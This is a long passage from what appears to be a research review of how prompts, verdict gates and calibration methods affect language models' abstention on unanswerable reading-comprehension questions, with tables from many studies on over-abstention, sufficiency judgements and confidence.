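The passages in the experiments above are at most a few paragraphs long. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) used texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). They shortened Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie humaine* to various lengths and inserted invented facts about its characters. They gave four models 30 questions on each text. Some asked directly for an inserted fact, some required an inference from the inserted facts, and some asked about things not in the text.

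The plain prompt tells the model to give the most logical answer it can infer from the text and doesn't mention abstaining. The other prompt adds that if the information is neither stated nor implied, the answer should be "Not mentioned in the text or story." It then forbids any assumption and ends with "Don't make it up." Because this prompt adds both an option to abstain and a prohibition, the study can't separate their effects. The table gives averages over ten text lengths and ten positions of the facts.

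| Model | No invented answer | Stated facts right | Inferences right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |

The added instruction barely changed the results for Gemini and Claude. Deepseek invented fewer answers with almost no loss of correct ones. The instruction had a large effect only on ChatGPT-5-mini, which improved but also gave fewer correct answers. Its break-even share is about 24% when stated facts and inferences are weighted equally.

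The loss of accuracy grew steeply with the length of the text. When the text filled ChatGPT-5-mini's entire 272,000-token limit, the instruction lowered accuracy from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences, while the share of questions without an invented answer rose from 73% to 90%. At these rates, the instruction raises overall accuracy only if more than about 52% of the questions are unanswerable, so it would lower accuracy in most realistic uses. A plausible explanation is that a model that has trouble finding a fact treats it as absent once the prompt includes a reply for absent facts.

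In one extreme case, the researchers scattered ten facts around the middle of a text of maximum length. Under the plain prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini correctly answered 6 of 10 questions about stated facts and 6 of 10 that required inference, and it avoided inventing an answer to 8 of 10 questions about absent facts. With the added instruction, it answered none of the first two kinds correctly and invented no answers to the third. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute such perfect scores for avoiding invention to excessive refusal. These results come from a single quiz, while the averages in the table rest on far more data.

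All four are cheap, fast models of the kind companies use for high-volume work, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. ChatGPT-5-mini also graded all the answers, including its own. A human independently graded 60 answers and gave 59 of them the same grade.

### Claims earlier in the conversation

In a real assistant, the instruction about abstaining is only one part of what the model reads, and earlier turns of the conversation can have effects of a similar size. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly measured the effect of earlier turns on four open-weight models. They collected wrong answers that each model had given without any documents, then asked the same question again with that wrong answer already in the conversation. They did not vary an answerability prompt.

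The wrong answer was either a tentative guess by the assistant, a flat statement by the assistant ("The answer is…"), or a claim by the user, who said they were certain and asked the model to confirm it. In one condition, the documents were on topic but did not contain the right answer, so the model should usually have abstained. The table gives the change in abstention rate, in percentage points, compared with the same question and documents without the earlier wrong answer.

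| Model | Assistant had stated the answer flatly | User insisted on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | not given | +21.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | near zero | near zero |

A confident earlier answer can therefore cancel much of the usual gain from an option prompt. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when there was no earlier claim. After the flat statement, it still abstained on 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160. Nemotron's figures are near zero because it gave a definite answer 98.6% of the time with these documents, so it had hardly any abstentions to lose.

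The large increases under insistence are harder to interpret. A model that can't confirm a claim from the documents may say so, and the scoring rule counts that as an abstention. Pagadala and colleagues point out that the speaker, the wording and the request to confirm all changed at once, so the increases may have little to do with social pressure. A user could still accidentally cause the same effect by asking an assistant to check a claim instead of asking an open question.

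Insistence also reduced accuracy when the documents contained the right answer. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% for gpt-oss, which more often replaced a correct answer with an abstention than with the user's claim. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%, and it mostly adopted the claim.

### Which experiments measured the cost

Whether a change of prompt is worth making depends on how many correct answers it loses, and not all of these designs recorded that.

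| Study | Could the baseline prompt already lead to a listed "don't know"? | What it measured on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | No | Correctness of the answers |
| Lavi and colleagues | No | Only whether the model answered or abstained |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Yes, as a choice | Correctness and abstention |
| Saadat and colleagues | Yes, with an explanation of when to use it | Abstention weighted by stated confidence; correctness only for all questions together |
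| Ebrahimzadeh and Salili | No | Correctness, separately for stated facts and inferences |

The search-agent study measured correctness too, but it varied the conversation and not the option to abstain.

The gap matters most for Llama on MuSiQue, where over-abstention rose from about 17% to 48%. If every additional abstention replaced a right answer, the option prompt would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 61% of questions are unanswerable, whereas it would do so at any share if they all replaced wrong answers. The Flan-T5 results on Natural Questions suggest that the additional abstentions replaced a mix of right and wrong answers, but finding the proportions would require a count of Llama's correct answers under each prompt.

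## Experiments that ask for a separate yes-or-no verdict

With an option prompt, the model decides in one reply whether the passage contains an answer and what that answer is. The model makes only the first decision when given a verdict prompt, and a short program acts on the result.

1. The program shows the model the passage and the question and asks only whether the passage is enough to answer the question.
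2. It reads the reply as "yes" or "no", or computes a probability from the scores the model gives to those two words.
3. After a "yes" it asks for the answer. After a "no" it abstains, or fetches more text and starts again.

The question in the first step can be very short. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, asked "Does the passage contain enough information to answer the question?" and had the model reply 1 for enough or 2 for not enough. They took whichever digit scored higher. To get a probability instead, one converts the two scores:

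P(yes) = e^(score of yes) ÷ (e^(score of yes) + e^(score of no))

With a probability, the operator can demand more than 50% before letting the model answer.

On test sets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged whether a question could be answered 85.6% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 and 87.0% on RepLiQA. On two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, its verdicts were correct 58.9% and 53.5% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

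The prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026) has the model return a true-or-false verdict and a list of what is missing, because a "no" alone doesn't indicate what further text the program should fetch. *MARA* (2026) adds a third reply, "Partially Sufficient", for relevant text that lacks critical details.

### A separate call or the same reply

The verdict can also come at the start of the reply that contains the answer, which saves a call. The prompt in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) roughly tells the model to reason and answer if the contexts are sufficient, and otherwise to acknowledge the gap in its reasoning and then output "I don't know". A separate call, however, lets the program enforce the verdict and allows a different, cheaper model to supply it.

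*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two designs. One method asked GPT-4o for a direct verdict. The other told the model to answer the question or reply "unanswerable" with a summary of what was missing, and counted "unanswerable" as a "no". The direct verdict was more accurate on five of the 11 datasets and the answering method on six, with average accuracies of 71.9% and 72.5%. The gaps on single datasets were larger. The answering method led by about 9 points on the full version of MuSiQue, and the direct verdict led by about 9 points on FaithEval, a benchmark made by removing the sentence containing the answer.

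The comparison is confounded because the direct verdict came with a worked example and the other method asked for an extra summary. Still, it doesn't suggest that a separate question is generally better than an option prompt at detecting missing answers. A stronger reason to ask separately is what one can do with the verdict afterwards.

### Sufficient context and the 115 labelled items

Joren and colleagues tested verdicts against careful human labels. They define a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. Under one of their rules for harder cases, a model may combine several facts from the context but may not invent the link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born, unless the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

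An ambiguous question can still have sufficient context. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it answers the question under either reading.

The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts from PopQA, Natural Questions and two other datasets, without looking at the reference answers or any model's replies. They made the items hard on purpose, so an insufficient context often mentions the person or thing in the question.

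Their verdict prompt is much longer than the one above. It told Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them one by one, write an explanation, and then output 1 or 0. A second version added one worked example. For comparison, the researchers ran FLAMe, a smaller Google model built for rating text, and two methods that need the reference answer: TRUE-NLI, which checks whether the context entails that answer, and a simple search for the answer string. The error counts below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

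| Method | Accuracy | Wrong "sufficient" | Wrong "insufficient" | Needs the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 93.0% | 4 | 4 | No |
| FLAMe | 87.8% | 10 | 4 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 7 | 8 | No |
| TRUE-NLI | 82.6% | 3 | 17 | Yes |
| String match | 80.9% | 7 | 15 | Yes |

The worked example produced a net gain of seven items. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval around 93.0% runs from roughly 87% to 96%, so the lead over the version without an example is only suggestive.

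TRUE-NLI did worse even though the researchers tuned its threshold on these same items. It rarely labeled an insufficient context sufficient, but it missed 17 sufficient ones, as expected of a method that checks for one particular answer when the context may support another. FLAMe has the opposite problem. It processes long contexts in 1,600-token pieces and labels the whole context sufficient if any piece passes, so each extra piece adds another chance of a wrong "yes".

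### What a gate's errors cost

A *gate* is a rule that withholds the answer after a "no". In the first section's example, 50 of the 100 questions are unanswerable, and the model gets 45 of the 50 answerable ones right. Suppose the verdict is wrongly "no" for 20% of the answerable questions and wrongly "yes" for 10% of the unanswerable ones, and that these errors are independent of which questions the model would get right.

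The gate blocks 10 answerable questions, 9 of which the model would have answered correctly, and lets through 40, of which 36 get a right answer. It also blocks 45 of the 50 unanswerable questions. Overall accuracy is therefore 36 + 45 = 81%, up from 45%. In general, with *p* the unanswerable share, *n* the rate of false "no" verdicts, *y* the rate of false "yes" verdicts and *a* the model's accuracy on answerable questions,

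overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *n*) × *a* + *p* × (1 − *y*)

Setting *a* to 1 gives the ceiling for a model that never answers an answerable question wrongly.

| Unanswerable share | No gate | With gate | Ceiling with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| 16.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 72.9% | 80.5% |

When 5% of questions are unanswerable, even a perfect answering model scores lower with this gate than the ordinary model scores without it, because the gate rejects a fifth of the answerable questions.

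Assuming that the gate's mistakes fall at random probably overstates how many right answers it loses. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) forced Qwen3-8B to answer questions it had abstained on. The model got 10.9% of them right, compared with 53.8% of the questions it had chosen to answer. If a gate's false "no" verdicts also fall mostly on questions the model would have missed, the gate loses fewer right answers than the table shows.

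Losses can still be severe in practice. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, tests a detector on 1,199 items, about half of them unanswerable without further context. The detector caught 99.3% of the unanswerable items but also blocked 53.3% of the answerable ones. Accuracy on the questions that got through was 85.9%, up from 57.6% with no detector, but only 23.7% of questions got through. Right answers therefore fell from about 58% of all items to about 20% (85.9% of 23.7%).

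A false "no" rate of 20% is also plausible. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system refused all 10 unanswerable questions and 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. It used a strict refusal instruction rather than a separate verdict, but the false refusal rate is calculated the same way. About half of the refusals of answerable questions came after the search had failed to find the supporting text, so they were correct given the supplied passage. For the other half, the passage contained the evidence.

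### Combining the verdict with confidence

A gate can discard correct answers even when all its verdicts are right. Leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context (see the first section), and a strict gate would discard all of those correct answers.

Joren and colleagues' rater called 55.4% of the contexts in MuSiQue insufficient. GPT-4o answered 83.4% of questions correctly when the context was rated sufficient and 61.4% when it was not. A strict gate, which would let the model answer only when the context was rated sufficient, would therefore cut its correct answers from about 71% of all questions to 37%, and would prevent wrong answers on at most 21%.

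Some of these right answers are lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions. Others combine the context with the model's memory. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role has to come from the model's memory. In other cases, the context was sufficient and the rater had mislabelled it.

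On the 115 hand-labelled items, by contrast, five models were right only 8–23% of the time when the context was insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones on 52 such items, and most people would accept a gate that blocked all 26 answers. Whether a gate is too strict therefore depends on how often the model can fill in what the context leaves out, and on whether the user would accept answers that the context doesn't fully support.

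Joren and colleagues' own remedy, which they call selective generation, treats the verdict as one piece of evidence. For each question they collect FLAMe's verdict and the model's own estimate that its answer is right (one version of this is P(True), which the next section covers). They then fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into one probability:

P(hallucination) = σ(*a* − *b* × verdict − *c* × confidence)

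Here the verdict is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system abstains when the probability is too high. A "no" raises the required confidence by *b* ÷ *c*, so the system can still answer if its confidence is high enough.

Adding the verdict raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone, with the same share of questions answered. The gain was over 10% for Google's Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two Wikipedia articles, when the system answered only its safest questions. It was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset with about 70% of questions answered. There was no gain for Gemma on MuSiQue, because the regression gave the verdict no weight. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and confidence alone flagged most of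 its errors.

Wagner trained classifiers to detect unanswerable questions from the output confidence of five models, but the classifiers reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. This may explain why the verdict adds information beyond confidence.

The researchers also tried training the model to abstain without a separate verdict. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. In some runs they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. The table gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

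| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Reference answers only | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| "I don't know" if insufficient | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Training on "I don't know" produced more abstention than training on answers alone. Compared with no training, it produced far less abstention and more wrong answers. This is probably weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the training runs were unstable and the researchers kept whichever version of the model gave the most right answers, which favours answering over abstaining.

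### Asking again after every tenth of the text

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no verdicts to reduce how much text a model read. They gave the model a text in cumulative steps of a tenth and asked after each step whether it had enough information to answer. The model stopped reading and answered after its first "yes".

Their self-sufficiency prompt opens with "Given the following context and question," and instructs the model to "determine if the context contains enough information needed to answer the question." The question and the context come next, followed by an instruction that the response should "strictly ONLY consist of" YES in double square brackets "if context is enough", or NO in the same brackets "if context is not enough". The prompt ends with "Omit any other output."

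The table compares these verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. "Sufficient" is the positive label for F1. The last two columns give answer accuracy when the model reads the full text and when it stops at the first "yes".

| Model | F1, prompt | F1, probes | Accuracy, short texts | Accuracy, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2 → 8.9 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
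| Ministral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2 → 30.0 | 28.5 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0 → 45.1 | 35.0 → 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 50.0 → 47.2 |

About half of the partial texts were sufficient, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 67. The 1B model scored below that and the 8B model barely above it. Xie and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge sufficiency emerges at around 14 billion parameters. The trend is clear enough, but they tested one model at each size, from three families, so some of it may reflect how each company trained its models. The probes scored higher than prompting at every size, but they had labelled training data, which prompting doesn't need.

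When the model is asked repeatedly, a false "yes" is much more harmful than a false "no", because it ends the reading before the answer appears, while a false "no" adds another tenth of the text. If the answer lies in the last tenth, the model has to say "no" correctly nine times in a row. With a 5% chance of a false "yes" each time, and independent errors, it would stop too early in 37% of cases. The same holds for any system that fetches text until a model answers "yes" to a verdict prompt.

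Stopping early raised the 70B model's accuracy on short texts from 37.1% to 48.3% for questions that need several facts, perhaps because there was less irrelevant text to distract it, but lowered it from 75.0% to 69.9% for the other questions. Reading less didn't save time, however. With the 14B model on long texts, the repeated verdicts took 10.5 seconds per question, compared with 9.0 seconds for reading everything.

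### Whether the verdict matches the model's own answers

A model's claim that it has enough information can be checked against the accuracy of its subsequent answers, as well as against human labels. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, ran this test on four recent models. They asked each model whether the available information was enough for it to answer correctly, with "A" for answering now and "S" for seeking more. They then compared the probability of "A" with the share of correct answers among ten that the same model gave from the same evidence.

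The largest mismatch came on MuSiQue questions that require a chain of three facts, each needed to look up the next. With only the first two facts, the average probability of "A" was 0.71, but only 6% of the answers were right. The probability rose with every useful paragraph, even though the first two facts rarely lead to a correct answer without the third.

A medical case shows the same thing. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen, and the diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, which only a biopsy confirms. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B put the probability of "A" at 0.96 and was right in two of ten attempts. With an X-ray added, the probability rose to 0.99 and the model was right in four of ten. With the biopsy as well, the probability was 1.00 and the model was right in all ten. The probability rose with accuracy, but a threshold that separated the version with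 the biopsy from the other two would have to lie between 0.99 and 1.00, which would be hard to choose in advance.

The raw verdicts still help identify which answers to trust. Their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across models and datasets. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 55.2% for the tenth of questions with the highest probability of "A", while the study's three Qwen models averaged between 25% and 31% over all questions.

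Li and colleagues then trained the models to match the probability of "A" to their success rates. The AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.86, and the 0.71 figure for the incomplete chain fell to 0.16. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the success rates of another model, Kimi K2.6. The Qwen model predicted Kimi's success about as well as a trained Kimi did, which suggests that a model doesn't need special access to its own abilities to give a good verdict.

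*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that large reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, can to some extent detect internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Having them answer only after a separate "yes" verdict could help, provided that the verdict prompt elicits this internal judgement.

### Verdicts that depend on the run or the standard

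Jain and Garimella found that the same model can give opposite verdicts on the same passage. In one example, the passage reports that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to their tour, and the question is how much they earned from the tour. The model labeled the passage sufficient in one run and insufficient in another, on the grounds that the passage gives total earnings and not the tour's share. That objection is fair, although the dataset's label is "sufficient".

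They handle this by asking five times what information is missing, picking the most typical reply, and having a second model check whether that information is really absent. This method beat the direct verdict on 9 of the 11 datasets, including by 12.6 points on MuSiQue-Full, but scored 13 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 and 20 points lower on FaithEval. The checker accepted reasonable inferences, which do not count on those two benchmarks. For instance, it accepted a passage that named occupational stress as a hazard of teaching, even though the sentence saying that teachers are at high risk of burnout had been deleted.

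With a stricter checker, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 57.6% to 90.2% on FaithEval. Every FaithEval context in this test was insufficient, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The SQuAD 2.0 gain is better evidence that some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as sufficient context. If the prompt doesn't specify whether inference is allowed, the model may apply either standard.

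Some questions have no correct yes-or-no verdict. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) deals with questions that the available text covers only in part, where the model should answer the supported part and abstain on the rest. A yes-or-no gate has to either block the whole answer or let the unsupported part through.

### Bias towards "yes"

Direct tests have not found a consistent habit of saying "yes" in language models, so a tendency like that of people who agree with whatever an interviewer suggests may not explain Li and colleagues' results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, with options A and B, to the same questions in yes-or-no form. In English, the yes-or-no form increased replies equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability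 Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

Neither study asked whether a passage was sufficient, so their results can't settle what happens with verdict prompts. On the 115 hand-labelled items, Gemini 1.5 Pro made about as many errors in one direction as in the other, both with and without the worked example. Li and colleagues' prompt used the letters "A" and "S", so a bias toward the word "yes" can't explain the overconfidence in that study. The models seem to have treated related evidence as sufficient, and rewording the two replies would not fix that.

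## Measurements of calibration

A model can misjudge the probability that the passage contains an answer (its *answerability estimate*) or the probability that its own answer is right (its *answer confidence*). Researchers have measured answerability estimates under several prompts. None of the studies cited here compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer confidence on passage questions with and without an answerability prompt, so conclusions about the prompt's effect on answer confidence are inferred from related experiments.

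### The probability of "I don't know"

When a prompt offers an abstaining reply as an option, the probability the model gives that reply can serve as an estimate of answerability, without an extra question. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 113 multiple-choice news questions, 50 of them unanswerable from the supplied documents. Every prompt included "I don't know" among the choices, so the experiment compares wordings and can't show the effect of adding the option.

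The base prompt contained only the documents, the question and the choices. One variant added "based on the given text" to the question, and another opened with an instruction written by a language model. The opinion prompt presented the documents as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The reasoning was that a model can answer a factual question from memory but has to read the text to learn what Bob thinks. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The first two columns of figures are for prompts without worked examples.

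| Prompt | Abstention recall | Wrong replies, all questions | Brier, no examples | Brier, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.6% | 31.5% | 0.294 | 0.112 |
| "Based on the given text" | 65.3% | 15.6% | 0.146 | 0.080 |
| Instruction | 81.6% | 8.3% | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| Opinion | 83.3% | 7.4% | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| Opinion and instruction | 87.8% | 5.6% | 0.052 | 0.034 |

Estimating a 56% chance that each question could be answered would score about 0.247, so GPT-3.5's estimates under the base prompt were worse than a constant guess. Under the best prompt they were very good. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer to every answerable question under every prompt, so the improvement did not reduce its accuracy on this test.

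However, the Brier scores add little to the error rates. A forecaster that gives only 0% or 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate, and GPT-3.5's Brier score was close to its error rate in every row. Its probabilities were therefore probably near 0% or 100%, and a better prompt moved many unanswerable questions from the wrong extreme to the right one. That makes the replies more reliable, but it doesn't give an operator a graded estimate for setting a threshold.

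Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, abstained far more after the prompt was changed and examples were added, but its estimates hardly improved. With the base prompt and no examples, its abstention recall was 14.3% and it answered 88.7% of the answerable questions correctly. With the combined prompt and three examples, its abstention recall rose to 91.8%, but it answered only 43.5% of the answerable questions correctly. Its Brier score fell only from 0.300 to 0.260, still worse than the constant forecast. The prompt and examples had mostly made the model more likely to abstain on any question, answerable or not.

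Zhou and colleagues also found that the opinion prompt barely changed or worsened the Brier scores of smaller models related to GPT-3.5. They suspect that models with weaker reading comprehension are uncertain about many answerable questions, and that the prompt leads them to answer "I don't know" to these.

### Calibrating the abstention reply

A model's raw probability for the abstaining reply may be badly scaled and still contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues recovered that information in two steps. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B an option prompt with the fixed reply UNANSWERABLE and, before either model wrote anything, computed

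score = −log P(UNANSWERABLE, given the prompt)

A reply with a 50% probability has a score of 0.7, and one with a 1% probability scores 4.6, so a higher score means that the model is more likely to answer. The researchers took questions with known labels and fitted a curve from the score to the share that were answerable. For SQuAD 2.0 they used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. They then applied the curve to questions from new articles.

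The table gives Brier scores for the resulting probabilities, for the score combined with a probe of the model's activations, and for the probe alone. The constant forecast is the overall share of answerable questions.

| Dataset and model | Constant forecast | Abstention score | Score and probe | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
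| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.042 |

The abstention score alone reduced error by between half and three fifths relative to the constant forecast, so a single option prompt can give a fairly good estimate of answerability. Each dataset had only one prompt, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed to this reduction.

Adding the probe improved the estimates in all four cases, and the 98.75% confidence intervals for the gains exclude zero. On SQuAD 2.0, the gain also held when the abstention score had access to the labels used to train the probe. The RepLiQA gains are weaker evidence, because a classifier given only the number of words in the question and the passage scored 0.041 there, better than either model's abstention score and about the same as Gemma's probe.

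Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking of the questions, as a comparison of two probes illustrates. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on unanswerable questions with their original passages, such as a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc, and the other on the same questions with the passages deleted. After recalibration on the same labelled examples, the probes for Qwen on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.088 and 0.106. Discrimination accounted for 0.015 of the 0.018 gap and miscalibration for 0.002, with the rest due to rounding.

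Both probes had already been through the step that removes most miscalibration, so they differed mainly in ranking. The probe trained without passages had an easier task and seems to have learned less from it. In cross-validation, such probes separated answerable questions from blank passages with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Against real passages that lacked the answer, their AUROC ranged from 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer.

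The same procedure would be a good test of answerability prompts, though none of the studies cited here uses it that way. One could compute the abstention score under two wordings of the prompt, recalibrate both sets of scores on the same labelled questions, and compare the Brier scores. If one wording only made the model more likely to abstain, recalibration should remove most of the difference.

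Better thresholds can improve results without better ranking. The filter described in the first section used both the abstention score and the probe, and it raised Gemma's word-overlap F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 9 points. The calibrated abstention score alone raised it by 7.5 points, because Gemma had been answering many questions that it would have declined if its probabilities had been properly scaled. Qwen gained less than a point from the same treatment, so the usual advice to recalibrate an option prompt will help some models far more than others.

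### False premises and answer confidence

Many systems abstain whenever answer confidence is low, without estimating whether the question can be answered. This works only if models are less confident in their answers to unanswerable questions. Wagner tested this assumption on 500 sound questions from Reddit and 500 that rest on a false premise. This set avoids a weakness of SelfAware, the question set in his other experiments. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ so much from its answerable ones in subject and vocabulary that a classifier can detect most of them from the words alone.

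The table gives the range of AUROC across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The word classifier uses only the text of the question, so it has one value per dataset.

| Signal | SelfAware | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), asked directly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True), asked after the answer | not given | 0.54–0.58 |
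| "Is the premise sound?" | not given | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |

On the Reddit questions, answer confidence was almost useless for identifying false premises, because the models answered questions that had them as fluently as questions that didn't. Asking the models directly worked somewhat better, but the best score was only 0.67, and one model did worse than guessing because it affirmed nearly every premise.

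Answer confidence can help detect some kinds of unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about countries that don't exist, the model was less confident when it met the unfamiliar names, and answer confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90. It is less reliable for questions about familiar things that contain a wrong assumption. None of these questions came with a passage, but answer confidence could plausibly fail in the same way when a passage covers the right subject but lacks the answer.

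As the first section described, an instruction to check premises makes models object to sound premises as well as false ones. Without it, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B explicitly objected to any premise. With it, Llama objected to 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, while Qwen objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. Treating each decision to object as a crude score gives an AUROC of about 0.59 for Llama and 0.49 for Qwen, so Qwen's objections did not distinguish false premises from sound ones.

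These results are compatible with the good Brier scores on SQuAD 2.0. Zhang and colleagues scored the probability of an abstaining reply that their prompt had introduced, while Wagner scored the words of the answer. The datasets also differ, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to the prompt. Still, anyone who uses an option prompt should probably check the probability of the abstaining reply before relying on the confidence of the answer.

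### Confidence in the answers that remain

An option prompt can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy just by removing answers to unanswerable questions, as the invented example in the first section showed. The scores Slobodkin and colleagues reported in 2023 imply that Flan-T5's answered accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 rose from about 50% to about 78% with the option prompt. If its average confidence had stayed the same, somewhere above 78%, the gap would have shrunk by about 28 points without any change in how the model judged its answers.

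*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' stated confidence with their accuracy on several tests. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easy science questions and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

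The likely explanation is that models adjust their stated confidence too little for difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given margin. When the margin was one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. As the margin widened, they became less overconfident and eventually underconfident. If an option prompt leads a model to abstain on unanswerable questions, the questions it still answers are easier on average, so it may be underconfident on them. This is an inference, because the study did not vary whether models had an option to abstain.

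Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) found in *Influences on LLM Calibration* that the ECE of models' own probabilities tended to fall as accuracy rose, across 12 models, four datasets and four prompt styles. A lower ECE after a change of prompt may therefore mean only that the model got more questions right.

Testing whether a prompt changes the confidence itself would require comparing only the questions that the model answers under both prompts. A lower ECE on those questions would be much better evidence of improved judgement than a lower ECE on all the answers given.

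### "None of the above" and self-assessment

Adding an abstention-like choice can also make calibration worse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. When they replaced the last choice with "none of the above", accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell considerably and calibration got worse, because even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 20 worked examples did not help.

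If "none of the above" replaces the right choice, it becomes the correct answer, and the model has to reject every other choice to find it, whereas an option prompt lets the model reply "I don't know" without ruling anything out. The result still suggests that a model can compare concrete answers well and yet badly misjudge the chance that none of them fits.

Asking the model about its answer afterwards worked better. Without examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. The model also judged short answers better when it saw five of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them, perhaps because disagreement among the attempts is a sign of doubt.

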